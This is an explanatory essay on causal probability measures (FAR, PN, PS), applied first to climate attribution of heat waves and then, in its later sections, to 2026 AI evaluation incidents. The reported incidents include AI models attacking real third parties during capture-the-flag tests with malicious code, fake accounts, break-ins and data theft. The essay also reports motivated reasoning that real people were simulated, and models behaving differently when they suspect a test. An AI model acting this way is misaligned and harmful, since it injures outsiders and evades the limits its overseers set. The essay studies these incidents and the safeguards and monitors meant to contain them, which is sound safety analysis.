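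The event also needs a definition. The 2004 study counted a summer as a heat wave if the average temperature from June to August, over a large area of southern Europe, was more than 1.6°C above the 1961–1990 mean. The figure for 2003 was 2.3°C. Allen and colleagues explain that every weather event is unprecedented if described in enough detail, so a definition that closely fits what happened will make any event look very improbable. The 1.6°C threshold was just above the previous record, set in 2001, and someone might plausibly have asked early in 2003 how likely a new record was. But this definition covers a whole season and a large region, whereas most of the deaths occurred in early August, when the most intense heat was concentrated in much smaller areas.

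Because climate models are imperfect, the study used observed temperatures to adjust its model's estimate of the human effect. It scaled the simulated response to emissions up and down and kept the versions consistent with European summer temperatures over the twentieth century. This gave a human contribution of about 0.5°C, plus or minus 0.2°C. The study then subtracted the plausible contributions from simulated present-day summers to obtain summers without human influence.

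In Allen and colleagues' later account, a summer above the threshold was roughly a 1-in-100-year event with human influence and closer to a 1-in-1,000-year event without it. The most likely FAR was about 0.85. The average over the range of possible models was 0.75, and a value below 0.5 was unlikely. They noted that human influence on southern European summers already appeared to pass the doubled-risk test that some American courts use.

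### Necessary but not sufficient

Hannart and colleagues reworked the case with Pearl's definitions. Their curves for the two climates left wide ranges for the return period, which is the average time between such summers: 100 to 1,000 years with emissions and 350 to 2,500 years without. For illustration they picked 125 and 1,250 years, so p1 = 0.008 and p0 = 0.0008. Then

PN = 1 − 0.0008/0.008 = 0.9

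PS = (0.008 − 0.0008)/(1 − 0.0008) = 0.0072

In IPCC terms, emissions were very likely a necessary cause of the heat wave and virtually certainly not a sufficient one. This result depends on the chosen return periods. If such a summer would have occurred once every 350 years without emissions, the probability of necessity (PN) would be 0.64.

PN equals the FAR here because exogeneity holds in a simulation and Hannart and colleagues find it physically unrealistic that emissions would prevent a heat wave of this kind (monotonicity). But while the FAR lets a scientist be 90 percent confident that emissions at least doubled the frequency of such summers, PN lets the scientist say that emissions probably caused this one, in the sense that it would not have happened without them. PN therefore gives a probabilistic answer to the question that Stott and colleagues called ill-posed, which was whether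 emissions caused the heat wave.

PS is low because such summers are rare, as serious accidents were in the oversight example. For common events the pattern is reversed. Suppose that summer temperatures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1°C, and that emissions raise every summer by 1°C. The measures then depend on how hot a summer has to be to count as the event:

| Summer warmer than | p0 | p1 | PN | PS |
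|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3°C above the old average | 0.001 | 0.023 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| 2°C above | 0.023 | 0.159 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 0.5°C above | 0.309 | 0.691 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1°C below | 0.841 | 0.977 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 2°C below | 0.977 | 0.999 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

In the top row, the old climate hardly ever produced such a hot summer, so emissions were probably necessary for one that occurs now. They are rarely sufficient, because most summers are cooler than that even with emissions. In the bottom row, nearly every summer is warm enough to count in either climate, so emissions are rarely necessary. But in the few years when the old climate would have fallen short, the extra degree is usually enough. The pattern reverses between the rows because PS for an event is PN for its absence. Hannart and colleagues conclude that emissions were virtually certainly a sufficient cause, but not a necessary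 one, of the summer of 2003 not being unusually cold.

### At least once in 200 years

The calculation so far concerns a heat wave in 2003 in particular. Hannart and colleagues also ask about a heat wave of this kind occurring at least once in 200 years, roughly the length of the industrial period. If each year is independent and the yearly probability stays the same, the probability of at least one is 1 minus the probability of none:

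p1 over 200 years = 1 − (1 − 0.008)^200 = 0.80

p0 over 200 years = 1 − (1 − 0.0008)^200 = 0.15

PN is then 0.81 and PS is 0.76, both rounded to 0.8 in the paper. Emissions now look like a likely necessary cause and a likely sufficient one. Only the period has changed, not the climate models or the yearly probabilities. Over a long enough period a heat wave becomes nearly certain with or without emissions, so PS approaches 1 and PN approaches 0.

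The figure of 0.8 assumes that the yearly probability was 0.008 throughout the last two centuries, as if the greenhouse gases of 2003 had been in the air since 1803, so it should not be taken as a finding about that period. Hannart and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect that a proper treatment would lower PN slightly and PS perhaps a lot. PN could also fall a lot. If the yearly probability stayed at 0.0008 for 150 years and then rose steadily to 0.008 over the last 50, PN would be 0.49 and PS 0.17. Lengthening the period strengthens the case for sufficiency only if the factor was present for most of it.

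### The judge and the planner

Hannart and colleagues contrast a judge, who looks back at one event and needs only the probability of necessity (PN), with a planner, who looks ahead. The year may also matter to the judge, for example if an insurance contract covers only 2003.

Climate planners need both PS and PN, for heat waves in general rather than for 2003 in particular. They need PS to estimate the harm from continued emissions, which depends on how reliably those emissions will produce heat waves, and PN to estimate how many heat waves cutting emissions would prevent. At the illustrative probabilities, PS for at least one such summer in the next 50 years is 0.30, about 40 times its value for a single year.

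PS, the planner's figure, can also change quickly while PN, the judge's figure, stays much the same. According to *Dramatically increasing chance of extremely hot summers since the 2003 European heatwave* (2014), summers that would have occurred twice a century in the early 2000s had become likely to occur twice a decade. If such summers would almost never occur naturally, PN is close to 1 at both dates, while PS for a single year rises from about 0.02 to about 0.2.

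In *Probabilities of Causation of Climate Changes*, Hannart and Naveau propose PNS, which can never exceed PN or PS, as a single number that would serve both purposes and be easier to explain to the public. They study long-term warming, and the result again depends on the definition. If "global warming" means any upward trend, it often happens naturally, so PN is modest. If it means a trend at least as steep as the observed one, even the simulations with emissions often fall short, so PS is low. They choose a threshold in between, where PNS is highest.

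Hannart and Naveau pick the definition that makes the causal evidence strongest, which is in some tension with the warning against tailoring an event to what happened. Their approach is reasonable for finding out whether the two climates differ, but a court should be wary of a party that picks its definition this way.

### Magnitude and probability

Hannart and colleagues discuss an objection they attribute to the climate scientist Kevin Trenberth, that no event has a single cause. They reply that the objection relies on a far too strict definition of a cause, as something both necessary and sufficient. The reply succeeds, but it doesn't establish which cause mattered most. A persistent area of high pressure may have been just as necessary for the heat of 2003 as the emissions were.

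A heat wave in Russia in 2010 led to a different dispute. One study found that human influence had played a negligible role, while another found that warming had made record-breaking heat five times as likely, which corresponds to a FAR of 0.8. Otto explains that these findings are largely compatible because the studies measured different things. The first measured how much hotter climate change made the event, which was little compared with natural variability, while the second measured how much more often such heat occurs.

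Human influence can account for a small part of a heat wave's temperature and still multiply its risk, because a small shift in average temperature greatly changes the frequency of extremes. In 2003 it contributed about 0.5°C of the 2.3°C anomaly, roughly a fifth, but made the event several times more likely. Allen and colleagues compare this to a die loaded to double the chance of a six. The loading accounts for half the probability of rolling a six, but it makes no sense to attribute three of the six dots to it.

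The same figures show a problem with PN. Suppose emissions added 0.5°C to the summer's temperature. Without them, 2003 would have been 1.8°C above average, which still exceeds the 1.6°C threshold, so emissions would not have been necessary for the event as the study defined it. The PN of 0.9 applies when all we know about a summer is that it passed the threshold, and most such summers pass it narrowly. If the threshold had been 2.3°C, emissions would certainly have been necessary.

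But weather is chaotic, so a world without emissions might have had completely different weather in 2003. The chance of a heat wave in that world would have been 0.0008, which makes PN 0.999. The probability that the event would have happened without the emissions can therefore be anywhere from about 0 to 1, depending on how one defines the event and how much of the actual weather one keeps in the imagined world. A court would have to decide both before a climate model could help.

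### Keeping the weather fixed

Some climate scientists use a "storyline" approach, in which they deliberately take the large-scale weather pattern of an event as given and ask how much hotter or wetter human influence made the event. García-Portela and Maraun, in *Overstating the effects of anthropogenic climate change*, quote one of its main advocates, Theodore Shepherd, who likens it to accident investigation, where investigators assess each of several contributing factors conditionally on the others. The approach resembles Pearl's treatment of the slippery path, which also holds the circumstances of the day fixed.

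Its advocates do this because models agree fairly well on how a warmer climate affects temperature and moisture, but much less on how it affects storm tracks and areas of high pressure, where the change can differ from one run to the next. A study that simulates both may be inconclusive even if emissions did make the event worse.

Scientists who favour the probabilistic method object that the storyline approach could overstate human influence, because it will always find some. Suppose that without emissions a certain weather pattern occurs in 2 percent of summers and leads to extreme heat in a tenth of those summers, so p0 is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. With emissions, the pattern leads to extreme heat four times as often. Given the pattern, the FAR is 0.75. But if emissions also halve the pattern's frequency, p1 is 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004 and the FAR is only 0.5. If emissions double its frequency instead,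 p1 is 0.04 × 0.4 = 0.016 and the FAR is 0.875, so taking the pattern as given would understate the influence of emissions.

Otto cites a study which found that climate change had made extreme spring rainfall in the United Kingdom less likely, even though warmer air holds more water. Someone who analysed only the moisture would have concluded that emissions made such rain worse, and would have missed that it had become rarer.

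Philosophers of science, including Elisabeth Lloyd and Naomi Oreskes, took the critics to mean that the storyline approach tends to exaggerate. García-Portela and Maraun point out that the critics said only that it could. They argue that fixing the weather does not necessarily lead to exaggeration, and that the probabilistic method has much the same problems, because it depends on unreliable simulations of weather patterns and on how scientists define the event. They are right that neither method is safer in general, but only the probabilistic method gives p1 and p0. Risser, Ombadi and Wehner (2024), in *Granger causal inference for climate change attribution*, note that storylines show the change in an event's magnitude and not in its probability. A storyline is therefore the method to use for finding how much of a flood's depth was due to warming, but it cannot give the FAR on its own.

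### Events too rare to count

According to Hannart and colleagues, a typical study has 10 to 100 simulation runs for each climate. At their illustrative probabilities, 100 runs with emissions would contain, on average, less than one heat wave like that of 2003. Without emissions, there is about an 8 percent chance that 100 runs would contain any. Counting heat waves therefore can't give a reliable estimate of either probability, and scientists have to fit a curve to the simulated temperatures and extend it to the extremes.

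The 2004 study used a bell curve, which gave a smaller increase in risk than the extreme-value curve that Allen and colleagues preferred three years later. They acknowledged that they had too few simulations to tell which curve was correct.

Estimates for the June 2021 heat wave in the Pacific Northwest show how uncertain the results can be. An early study found that climate change had made the event at least 150 times as likely. Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, put the factor above 10,000 for the part of the event in the United States, with a lower limit of only 7. They attribute the difference between the two studies to how each defined the event and to how unlikely the event was.

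These factors give similar values of the FAR: 0.86 for a factor of 7, 0.993 for a factor of 150 and 0.9999 for a factor of 10,000. A judge who needs only a PN above one half can therefore ignore most of the disagreement. The disagreement still matters to a planner, because the damage from future heat waves depends on how often they occur.

Running a model more times cannot correct a mistake in it. Different models may share the same error, and since history happened only once, nobody can check a simulated probability directly against observed frequencies. Risser and colleagues conclude that model results are trustworthy only for variables that the models simulate well. The coarse models that scientists use for long simulations do not simulate hurricanes, severe storms or even some heat waves well.

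An alternative method uses observations alone to estimate how the weather has varied with greenhouse gases and natural cycles. This avoids errors in climate models but brings back confounding, because other influences may have changed over the same period. Risser and colleagues recommend using both methods, and they have more confidence in a result when the two agree.

### From emissions to individual producers

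A court can't determine whom to hold liable for a heat wave just from a finding that human emissions caused it. Quilcaille and colleagues tried to solve this problem for 213 heat waves between 2000 and 2023, including the one in France in August 2003. They examined 180 "carbon majors", the companies and states that are large producers of fossil fuels and cement. They counted the emissions from customers burning the fuel as well as the producers' own, which brought the 180's share to 57 percent of all human carbon dioxide emissions since 1850.

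The researchers first estimated how the probability of each heat wave depends on global temperature. They then used a simplified climate model to remove one producer's emissions at a time and calculate how much cooler the world would have been. They combined these results to estimate each producer's effect on each heat wave.

Climate change had made all 213 heat waves more likely. The smallest increase was 22 percent (a FAR of 0.18), for a heat wave in India in 2006. Climate change had made 55 of the heat waves at least 10,000 times as likely. The carbon majors together accounted for about half of the increase in the heat waves' intensity since preindustrial times.

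Dividing the increase in probability among producers is harder, because each producer's effect depends on what the others emitted. For example, if a heat wave has a natural probability of 0.001 and two equal producers each multiply it by 10, the probability becomes 0.1. Removing either producer would lower it by 0.09, but adding either one to a natural climate would raise it by only 0.009. Quilcaille and colleagues calculate both figures and average them, which gives each producer a share of 0.0495. The two shares add up to 0.099, the total increase.

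In this example, PN for each producer is 1 − 0.01/0.1 = 0.9, and the two values add up to 1.8. The averaged shares avoid this double counting, which makes them more suitable for dividing damages. But a claimant would still need a PN under the "but for" test, and an averaged share is not a PN.

In the most widely quoted results, Quilcaille and colleagues report that the emissions of even the smallest producer, Elgaugol, made 16 heat waves at least 10,000 times more likely, and that those of the largest, the former Soviet Union, did the same for 53. These factors compare a producer's averaged share with the natural probability, which can be almost zero. Suppose a heat wave has a natural probability of one in a billion and a present probability of one in a hundred. Removing a small producer might lower the present probability by 0.00002, and adding it to a natural climate might make practically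 no difference. Its averaged share would be 0.00001, which is 10,000 times the natural probability, but its PN would be only 0.002. The averaged figure doesn't justify the paper's conclusion that such a producer's emissions alone would have made the heat waves possible.

Scientific American reports that the numbers for individual producers are also often highly uncertain, largely because the most extreme heat waves are so rare. The method assumes that if one producer had sold nothing, the others would not have sold more. A defendant could reply that its customers would have bought the same fuel elsewhere, and climate models cannot determine whether they would have.

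Lawyers have been interested in this research from the beginning. Grist's *Study says human activity raises risk of heat waves; lawsuits possible* reported in 2004 that Allen had written a companion article with a senior British lawyer, arguing that the human share of the risk was approaching a level that might matter to a court. Tandon (2025) writes in *Study links world's top oil and gas firms to 200 'more intense'* that attribution studies already help judges determine liability. Quilcaille told Tandon that he hoped lawyers would use the new results, but that assigning responsibility was not his role as a scientist. Christopher Callahan, who has studied the economic losses from individual producers' emissions, said that a plaintiff must connect a particular emitter to a particular harm. A seasonal average over southern Europe does not by itself establish that connection for the death of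 one person in Paris.

Heat waves suit these measures unusually well. Climate models rest on known physics, and scientists had tested them against a century of temperature records before using them to attribute heat waves to a cause. Greenhouse gases act on the weather from outside, so a modeller can remove them from a simulation without changing anything else by hand. Thermometers show whether a summer passed the threshold that defines the event. Heavy rain is just as easy to measure, and the emissions are the same, but the models simulate the weather patterns that bring it less reliably, so the estimates of p1 and p0 are less reliable too.

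## The UK AI Security Institute incident of July 2026

Investigators can restart an AI model from just before something went wrong, change one thing in its record and count how often the harm recurs, much as climate scientists compare paired simulations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, used this method after an accident in one of its own tests.

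AISI had set a capture-the-flag challenge, an exercise in finding protected data in a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models attempted it in 122 runs. In 10 of these runs, a model took unauthorised actions on the live internet against real people or organisations. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, according to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) by Anthropic, the model's developer. In the worst of them, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. A human reviewer refused it, and AISI has found no resulting damage. The "harm" in the calculations below is therefore the attack itself or, for the July runs, any unauthorised action.

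The July runs give a rough FAR for the choice of model. GPT-5.6 Sol, made by OpenAI, took unauthorised actions in one of its 35 runs. With p1 = 9/43 = 0.21 and p0 = 1/35 = 0.03, the FAR for using Mythos 5 instead of GPT-5.6 Sol is 0.86. AISI published counts and attack rates but no FAR, so this figure and the later ones are not AISI's. The estimate is fragile, because a second GPT-5.6 Sol run with unauthorised actions would have lowered it to 0.73.

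The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used the accounts. The formulas for PN and PS assume that what happens in one case does not affect the others. If the first agent had stayed within its limits, some later agents might have too, and a PN calculated separately for each run omits that effect.

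### How the replays worked

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the most serious run, using a routine feature of long tasks. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around it periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary, and the model continues from there. Editing the summary changes the information the model has about its own past.

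The investigators cut the record off where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code, and produced a summary in the usual way. The summary contained words like "persona" and "sim", as if the real people were part of the exercise, so the investigators replaced those words with neutral ones in every version. They then added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. In separate clarifications, they stated that the maintainer was not an authorised target, warned of consequences for real people, and pointed out that the attack would not lead to the flag. In others, they removed or corrected details that Mythos 5 had cited as signs of a staged target.

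Mythos 5 continued its task from the edited summary for up to 50 turns in a simulation. None of its commands reached a real computer. Another model, Claude Opus 5, made up realistic replies without internet access, basing them on the original record where possible. Opus 5 then classified each replay. A replay counted as an attack if Mythos 5 completed, attempted or prepared for a harmful action against the maintainer. The investigators ran 25 replays with no clarifications, 25 with two, 25 with four and so on up to 16, choosing at random which ones to include.

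The shares of replays that end in an attack give p1 and p0. Exogeneity holds within the experiment because the investigators decide what goes into the summary.

### Missing facts and a missing order

The factor here is the missing information about the maintainer. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays with 16 clarifications, and the attack rate did not change as the number of clarifications rose. Both p1 and p0 are 1, so the FAR is 0. With only 25 replays, the true attack rate with clarifications could be as low as about 0.87, which would put the FAR at 0.13, but a large effect is very unlikely.

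This counts against the most charitable explanation of the incident, that Mythos 5 attacked a real person because its record contained no evidence that the person was real. When the investigators stopped the task and questioned Mythos 5, about four clarifications were enough on average for it to answer more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would do harm. It still attacked when it resumed the task.

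The score of 0 applies to the missing information, not to the false belief that the maintainer was simulated. The investigators repeated their questions after every turn of the 25 replays with 16 clarifications, and as the attack went on, Mythos 5 answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. Its new observations did not justify this. Opus 5 judged that they were evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the replays, and evidence for one in a single replay. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, which means reasoning toward whatever conclusion makes the current plan acceptable. If they are right, the belief was partly a product of the attack, and supplying facts is a poor way to remove it. The edits changed only the evidence for the belief, so testing whether the belief was necessary would require changing it directly.

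The investigators then added a section to the summary that ordered Mythos 5 not to attack. Attacks fell from 25 in 25 to 3 in 25, so for the missing order

FAR = 1 − 0.12/1 = 0.88

With only 25 replays, the 95 percent interval for the attack rate runs from about 0.04 to 0.30, so the FAR could be anywhere from about 0.70 to 0.96.

PN is also 0.88, and here it does not depend on monotonicity, because the upper and lower bounds on PN coincide when p1 is 1. Every replay without the order ended in an attack, so the order could not have provoked an attack that would not have happened anyway. The problem of chance that Robins and Greenland raised also disappears, because if an attack was certain without the order, its occurrence reveals nothing about luck.

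The 0.88 is for an order given on top of all 16 clarifications, and the investigators did not report a test of the order alone. Perhaps Mythos 5 would have disregarded an order to spare people whom it took for props. In that case, adding only the facts or only the order would have changed nothing, but adding both would have prevented most of the attacks. The attack would be overdetermined, meaning it had two or more causes, each of which would have been enough without the others. The missing facts and the missing order would each score 0, and investigators who tested one omission at a time would dismiss both. But the order might instead have worked just as well without the clarifications, and one more set of replays, with only the order added, would show whether it did.

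Besides the prohibition, the order contained a reminder that the people were real and outside the exercise, and an instruction to Mythos 5 to undo what it had already done to them. The order appeared in the summary, whereas operators normally put such limits in the instructions at the start. Järviniemi and colleagues mention this difference but still find it concerning that Mythos 5 went ahead in three replays.

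Counting preparation as an attack makes the score for missing information harder to interpret, because Mythos 5 submitted the code in July. If some of the 25 replays with full information only got as far as preparing, a few of them might have stopped before submitting anything, and the missing information would then score above 0 as a cause of the submission. As with the heat-wave threshold, the score depends on how broadly the event is defined.

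### Which model to compare with

Researchers can also replay the same record with a different model. Järviniemi and colleagues ran 225 replays with each of nine other models, using the same summaries. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, so the FAR for using Mythos 5 instead of Opus 5.5 is 1. Several other models often continued it. Across all ten models, 42 percent of the replays ended in an attack.

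The investigators also built a broader test of 100 simulated scenarios in which a model attempts a cybersecurity challenge after earlier attempts have failed. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, so p1 = 0.60. The FAR for using Mythos 5 depends on which model replaces it. The table also gives PS, calculated under monotonicity.

| Model used instead | Attack rate (p0) | FAR | PS |
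|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 0.995 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 1 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 1 | 0.60 |

The FAR ranges from 0.47 to 1 depending on the comparison model, even though the data for Mythos 5 are the same in every row. Someone could therefore play down the choice of Mythos 5 by comparing it with GPT-6 Astra, or stress it by comparing it with Opus 5.5. PS varies less because under monotonicity it cannot exceed Mythos 5's own attack rate. In a scenario where Opus 5 held back, Mythos 5 would have attacked with a probability of 0.60.

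Which row to use depends on the purpose of the inquiry. An inquiry into AISI's conduct in July should compare Mythos 5 with a model that AISI could have used then. GPT-5.6 Sol is the obvious candidate, since it took part in the same tests. Its FAR of 0.88 is reassuringly close to the 0.86 from the July runs, although the July figure covers a wider range of unauthorised actions and rests on one bad run. A company deciding whether to replace Mythos 5 should compare it with models on sale now. Even the first comparison is a little artificial for AISI, because it ran Mythos 5 to learn about that model and could not have done so with another.

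PN is less certain than the FAR, because p1 is no longer 1. With GPT-6 Astra as the alternative, PN could be anywhere from 0.47 to 1. If the two models' attacks were independent, PN would be 1 − 0.32 = 0.68. PN is probably between 0.47 and 0.68, since some scenarios are presumably more likely than others to lead both models to attack. All the models faced the same 100 scenarios, so calculating the bounds separately for each scenario could narrow them, as with the software and customer deployments in the oversight example.

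Equal attack rates can also have different explanations. According to their reasoning, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 refrained mostly because the attack was out of scope or harmful. GPT-5.5 refrained mostly because it met or expected practical obstacles, as did Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 in the runs where they did not attack. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack more where attacking is easier, and its FAR of 1 depends on how difficult the scenarios were. Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length that 153 of its 200 runs hit a text limit before reaching the planned number of turns. Longer runs might have raised its attack rate, in which case its FAR of 0.87 is too high.

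### Causes before the starting point

GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack in the 100 scenarios, and Mythos 5.1 attacked in 0.3 percent of the scenario runs. But both models often continued the attack in the replays, when the investigators gave them Mythos 5's summary. The replays used a looser definition of an attack, which explains part of the gap. The summary also put the models in a position they might never have reached by themselves. Mythos 5 had already chosen an outsider as its target, set up an account and posted in the maintainer's project, and the summary contained the plan for the next steps.

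Replays from this point cannot measure causes that act earlier. Suppose that Mythos 5 chooses an outsider as its target in 4 percent of runs, that clear information from the start would have cut this to 1 percent, and that the model always attacks the target it chooses. Then p1 is 0.04, p0 is 0.01 and the FAR for the missing information is 0.75. Replays that begin after the choice of target would still give a FAR of 0. Climate storylines have the same limitation when they take the weather pattern as given.

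Some evidence suggests that timing matters. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), an account of the two organisations' analyses, reports that recognising harm early reduced attacks, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. This is an association, and runs in which a model recognises the harm early may differ in other ways. It is consistent with the replays, where 16 clarifications came too late to make a difference.

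PS also depends heavily on the starting point. Measured from just before the attack, PS for the missing order is 1, because every replay without it ended in an attack. Measured from the start of a run, it is much lower. None of Mythos 5's 43 runs in July began with a specific instruction against using the open internet in this way, and 34 of them involved no unauthorised action. Even if such an instruction would have prevented the unauthorised actions in the other nine, PS for its absence would be 9/43, or 0.21.

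AISI names several contributing causes that were in place from the start. It deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity, to measure the most the models could do. It had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it look impossible to complete without going out of bounds.

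No experiment is needed to show that PN is 1 for open internet access, since a model with no connection cannot attack anyone outside. Oxygen also has a PN of 1 for a fire, but AISI could have restricted the internet access, and AISI (2026) now holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring and changes to the design of the tests. It is harder to decide how far missing safeguards, such as filters and monitors, can count as causes, and Anthropic's own test incidents raise the same problem.

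The effect of the mistaken instructions is a good candidate for measurement. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs that had them. This gives a p1, but for a different outcome, because the forbidden route was part of the simulated network. Calculating a FAR would also require the rate under correct instructions. AISI says that in some runs the agent took unauthorised actions even though it had what it needed to solve the task as intended, so the mistake cannot have been necessary for all of those actions.

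Replays from the beginning could measure these earlier causes, but they would require longer runs and many more of them. Suppose that correct instructions would reduce the share of runs with unauthorised actions from 21 percent to 7 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that reduction at the usual 5 percent significance level, investigators would need about 90 full-length runs with each set of instructions. They would need many more for the most serious kind of attack, which occurred in one run out of 43. Replays that start just before the attack produce the harm often enough to measure with 25 runs, but they leave out everything that made the situation likely.

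Järviniemi and colleagues suspect an even earlier cause, the training of Mythos 5, which may have favoured reasoning that lets a task continue whether or not the evidence supports that reasoning. They call their evidence for this indirect. Replaying a finished model cannot test the suspicion, because p0 would have to come from a model trained differently.

### Models that suspect a test

Anthropic and AISI both published their analyses on 23 October 2026. According to XenoSpectrum, both found that Mythos 5 behaved the most aggressively of the models they compared and that newer models behaved this way much less. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training, which teaches a model to keep to its intended limits, may have contributed to the decline. AISI, however, cannot rule out that the newer models were careful because they recognised that they were being tested.

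The difference matters for p0. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment in only 2 percent of the scenario runs, while newer Anthropic models considered this far more often. If Opus 5.5 refrains only when it suspects a test, its rate of 0 percent does not show what it would have done in July, when AISI was testing hacking skill and the targets were real. Exogeneity within the experiment does not justify applying the simulation's p0 to the real world.

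Opus 5.5 made no attacks in 300 runs. If the runs were independent and it did not recognise the test, its true attack rate is at most about 1 percent and the FAR is at least 0.98. Suppose instead that it recognised the test in 95 percent of the runs. Only the other 15 runs would then show how it behaves when it does not suspect a test, and no attacks in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 18 percent, so the FAR could be as low as 0.70. The FAR would fall below one half only if Opus 5.5 attacked in more than 30 percent of the cases where it did not suspect a test. Even with a good deal of test awareness, the results can therefore still support the conclusion that Mythos 5 was more dangerous than its successor, but not the claim that the successor would never have attacked.

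The size of the effect is unknown. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects figures from Anthropic's automated audits of its models on the share of transcripts in which a model's internal states linked an awareness of being tested to something it chose to do. The share was 32 percent for Opus 5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 43 percent for Mythos 5.2. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Calculating p0 requires that estimate, which one could get from pairs of scenarios that differ only in how easily a model can recognise them as tests.

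Suspicion can also raise the attack rate, since a model that thinks its tools are fake may attack because it thinks no one will be hurt. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes pre-release tests of that model in which every action was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and they left it out of their main replay analysis for that reason. If it attacked only half as often when it believed its tools were real, p0 would be 0.16, and the FAR for Mythos 5 would rise from 0.47 to 0.73. This makes the lowest figure in the table the least reliable.

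Simulated tools seem to be a smaller problem for Mythos 5 itself. In 9 percent of the replays, it considered whether its tool results were simulated, and in the 100 scenarios it treated the internet services as real more often than as simulated. In July, with real internet access, it had also described real people as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model reasons that nothing around it is real. They add that OpenAI has found such reasoning in 0.76 percent of its internal deployment traffic, where the work was real.

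## Anthropic's test incidents and the missing safeguards

AISI left its models connected to the internet on purpose. In Anthropic's tests of the same kind, the connection was open by mistake and there was almost no other safeguard, which makes them a real case of the weak oversight in the example of 10,000 deployments. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three incidents, and its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, added a fourth. The four incidents involved seven runs of capture-the-flag exercises, all built by the same outside company. The instructions wrongly stated that the model had no internet access and set no limits on where it could look for the flag.

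- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with nearly the same name and attacked it in four separate runs. In the worst of them it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
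- An unreleased research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down. It went looking for the target, broke into an unrelated company's system, and stopped when it recognised that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to give up, but the command for ending the task did not work. It then broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information.

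### The layers

Anthropic has tested or estimated what several safeguards would have done. It studied the first three incidents in depth and the Opus 4.6 incident only briefly.

| Safeguard | State during the tests | Anthropic's view of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | Open by mistake | Would have prevented the incidents |
| Filters against cyberattacks, as on released models | Off, to measure full ability | Would have blocked all three main incidents |
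| "Auto mode", which checks each action of a coding agent | Not in use | Would have blocked two of the three |
| Clear limits in the instructions | Absent | Would probably have kept the models off the internet |
| Live monitor that blocks escapes | Not yet built | Reliably catches such behaviour |

Auto mode would have denied 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the research model's. Anthropic suspects that the research model's run looked too much like an ordinary exercise, which auto mode has instructions not to block.

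The result for the filters is less informative than it looks. They would have ended each run almost at once, because the instructions describe an attack and the filters are designed to block them. PN for their absence is therefore 1 in the same sense as PN for the decision to hold the test, since in both cases the alternative is a world without the exercise. A live monitor is a fairer comparison because it lets the exercise go ahead and blocks only attempts to leave it. But Anthropic built its monitor after the incidents, and an inquiry into the company's conduct would have to decide whether it should have had one sooner.

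Investigators can estimate PN for the broken command in the Opus 4.6 run without an experiment, because they know the mechanism, as in Pearl's garden, and they also know that the model tried to stop. A working command would almost certainly have ended the run before the break-in, so PN for the fault is close to 1.

### Scores that add up to 3

Suppose a model tries to attack an outsider, and three safeguards could each stop it. Isolation fails in 1 out of 100 such runs, a filter in 1 out of 10 and a live monitor in 1 out of 5. If the failures are independent, all three safeguards fail in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002 of these runs, or 1 in 5,000.

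| Failure | How often | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 1% | 1 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |
| Filter | 10% | 1 | 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 |
| Live monitor | 20% | 1 | 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 |

PN is 1 for every failure because any one working layer would have prevented the harm. In cases of overdetermination, by contrast, every cause can have a PN of 0. PS for a failure is the chance that the other two layers have also failed, so it is low for all three. PS is highest for isolation because the other two layers fail more often.

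The three PNs add up to 3, so they cannot be shares of blame, as with Ted's smoking and the polluted road. When a company reports a PN of 1 for its contractor's mistake, the PN for its own missing monitor may also be 1.

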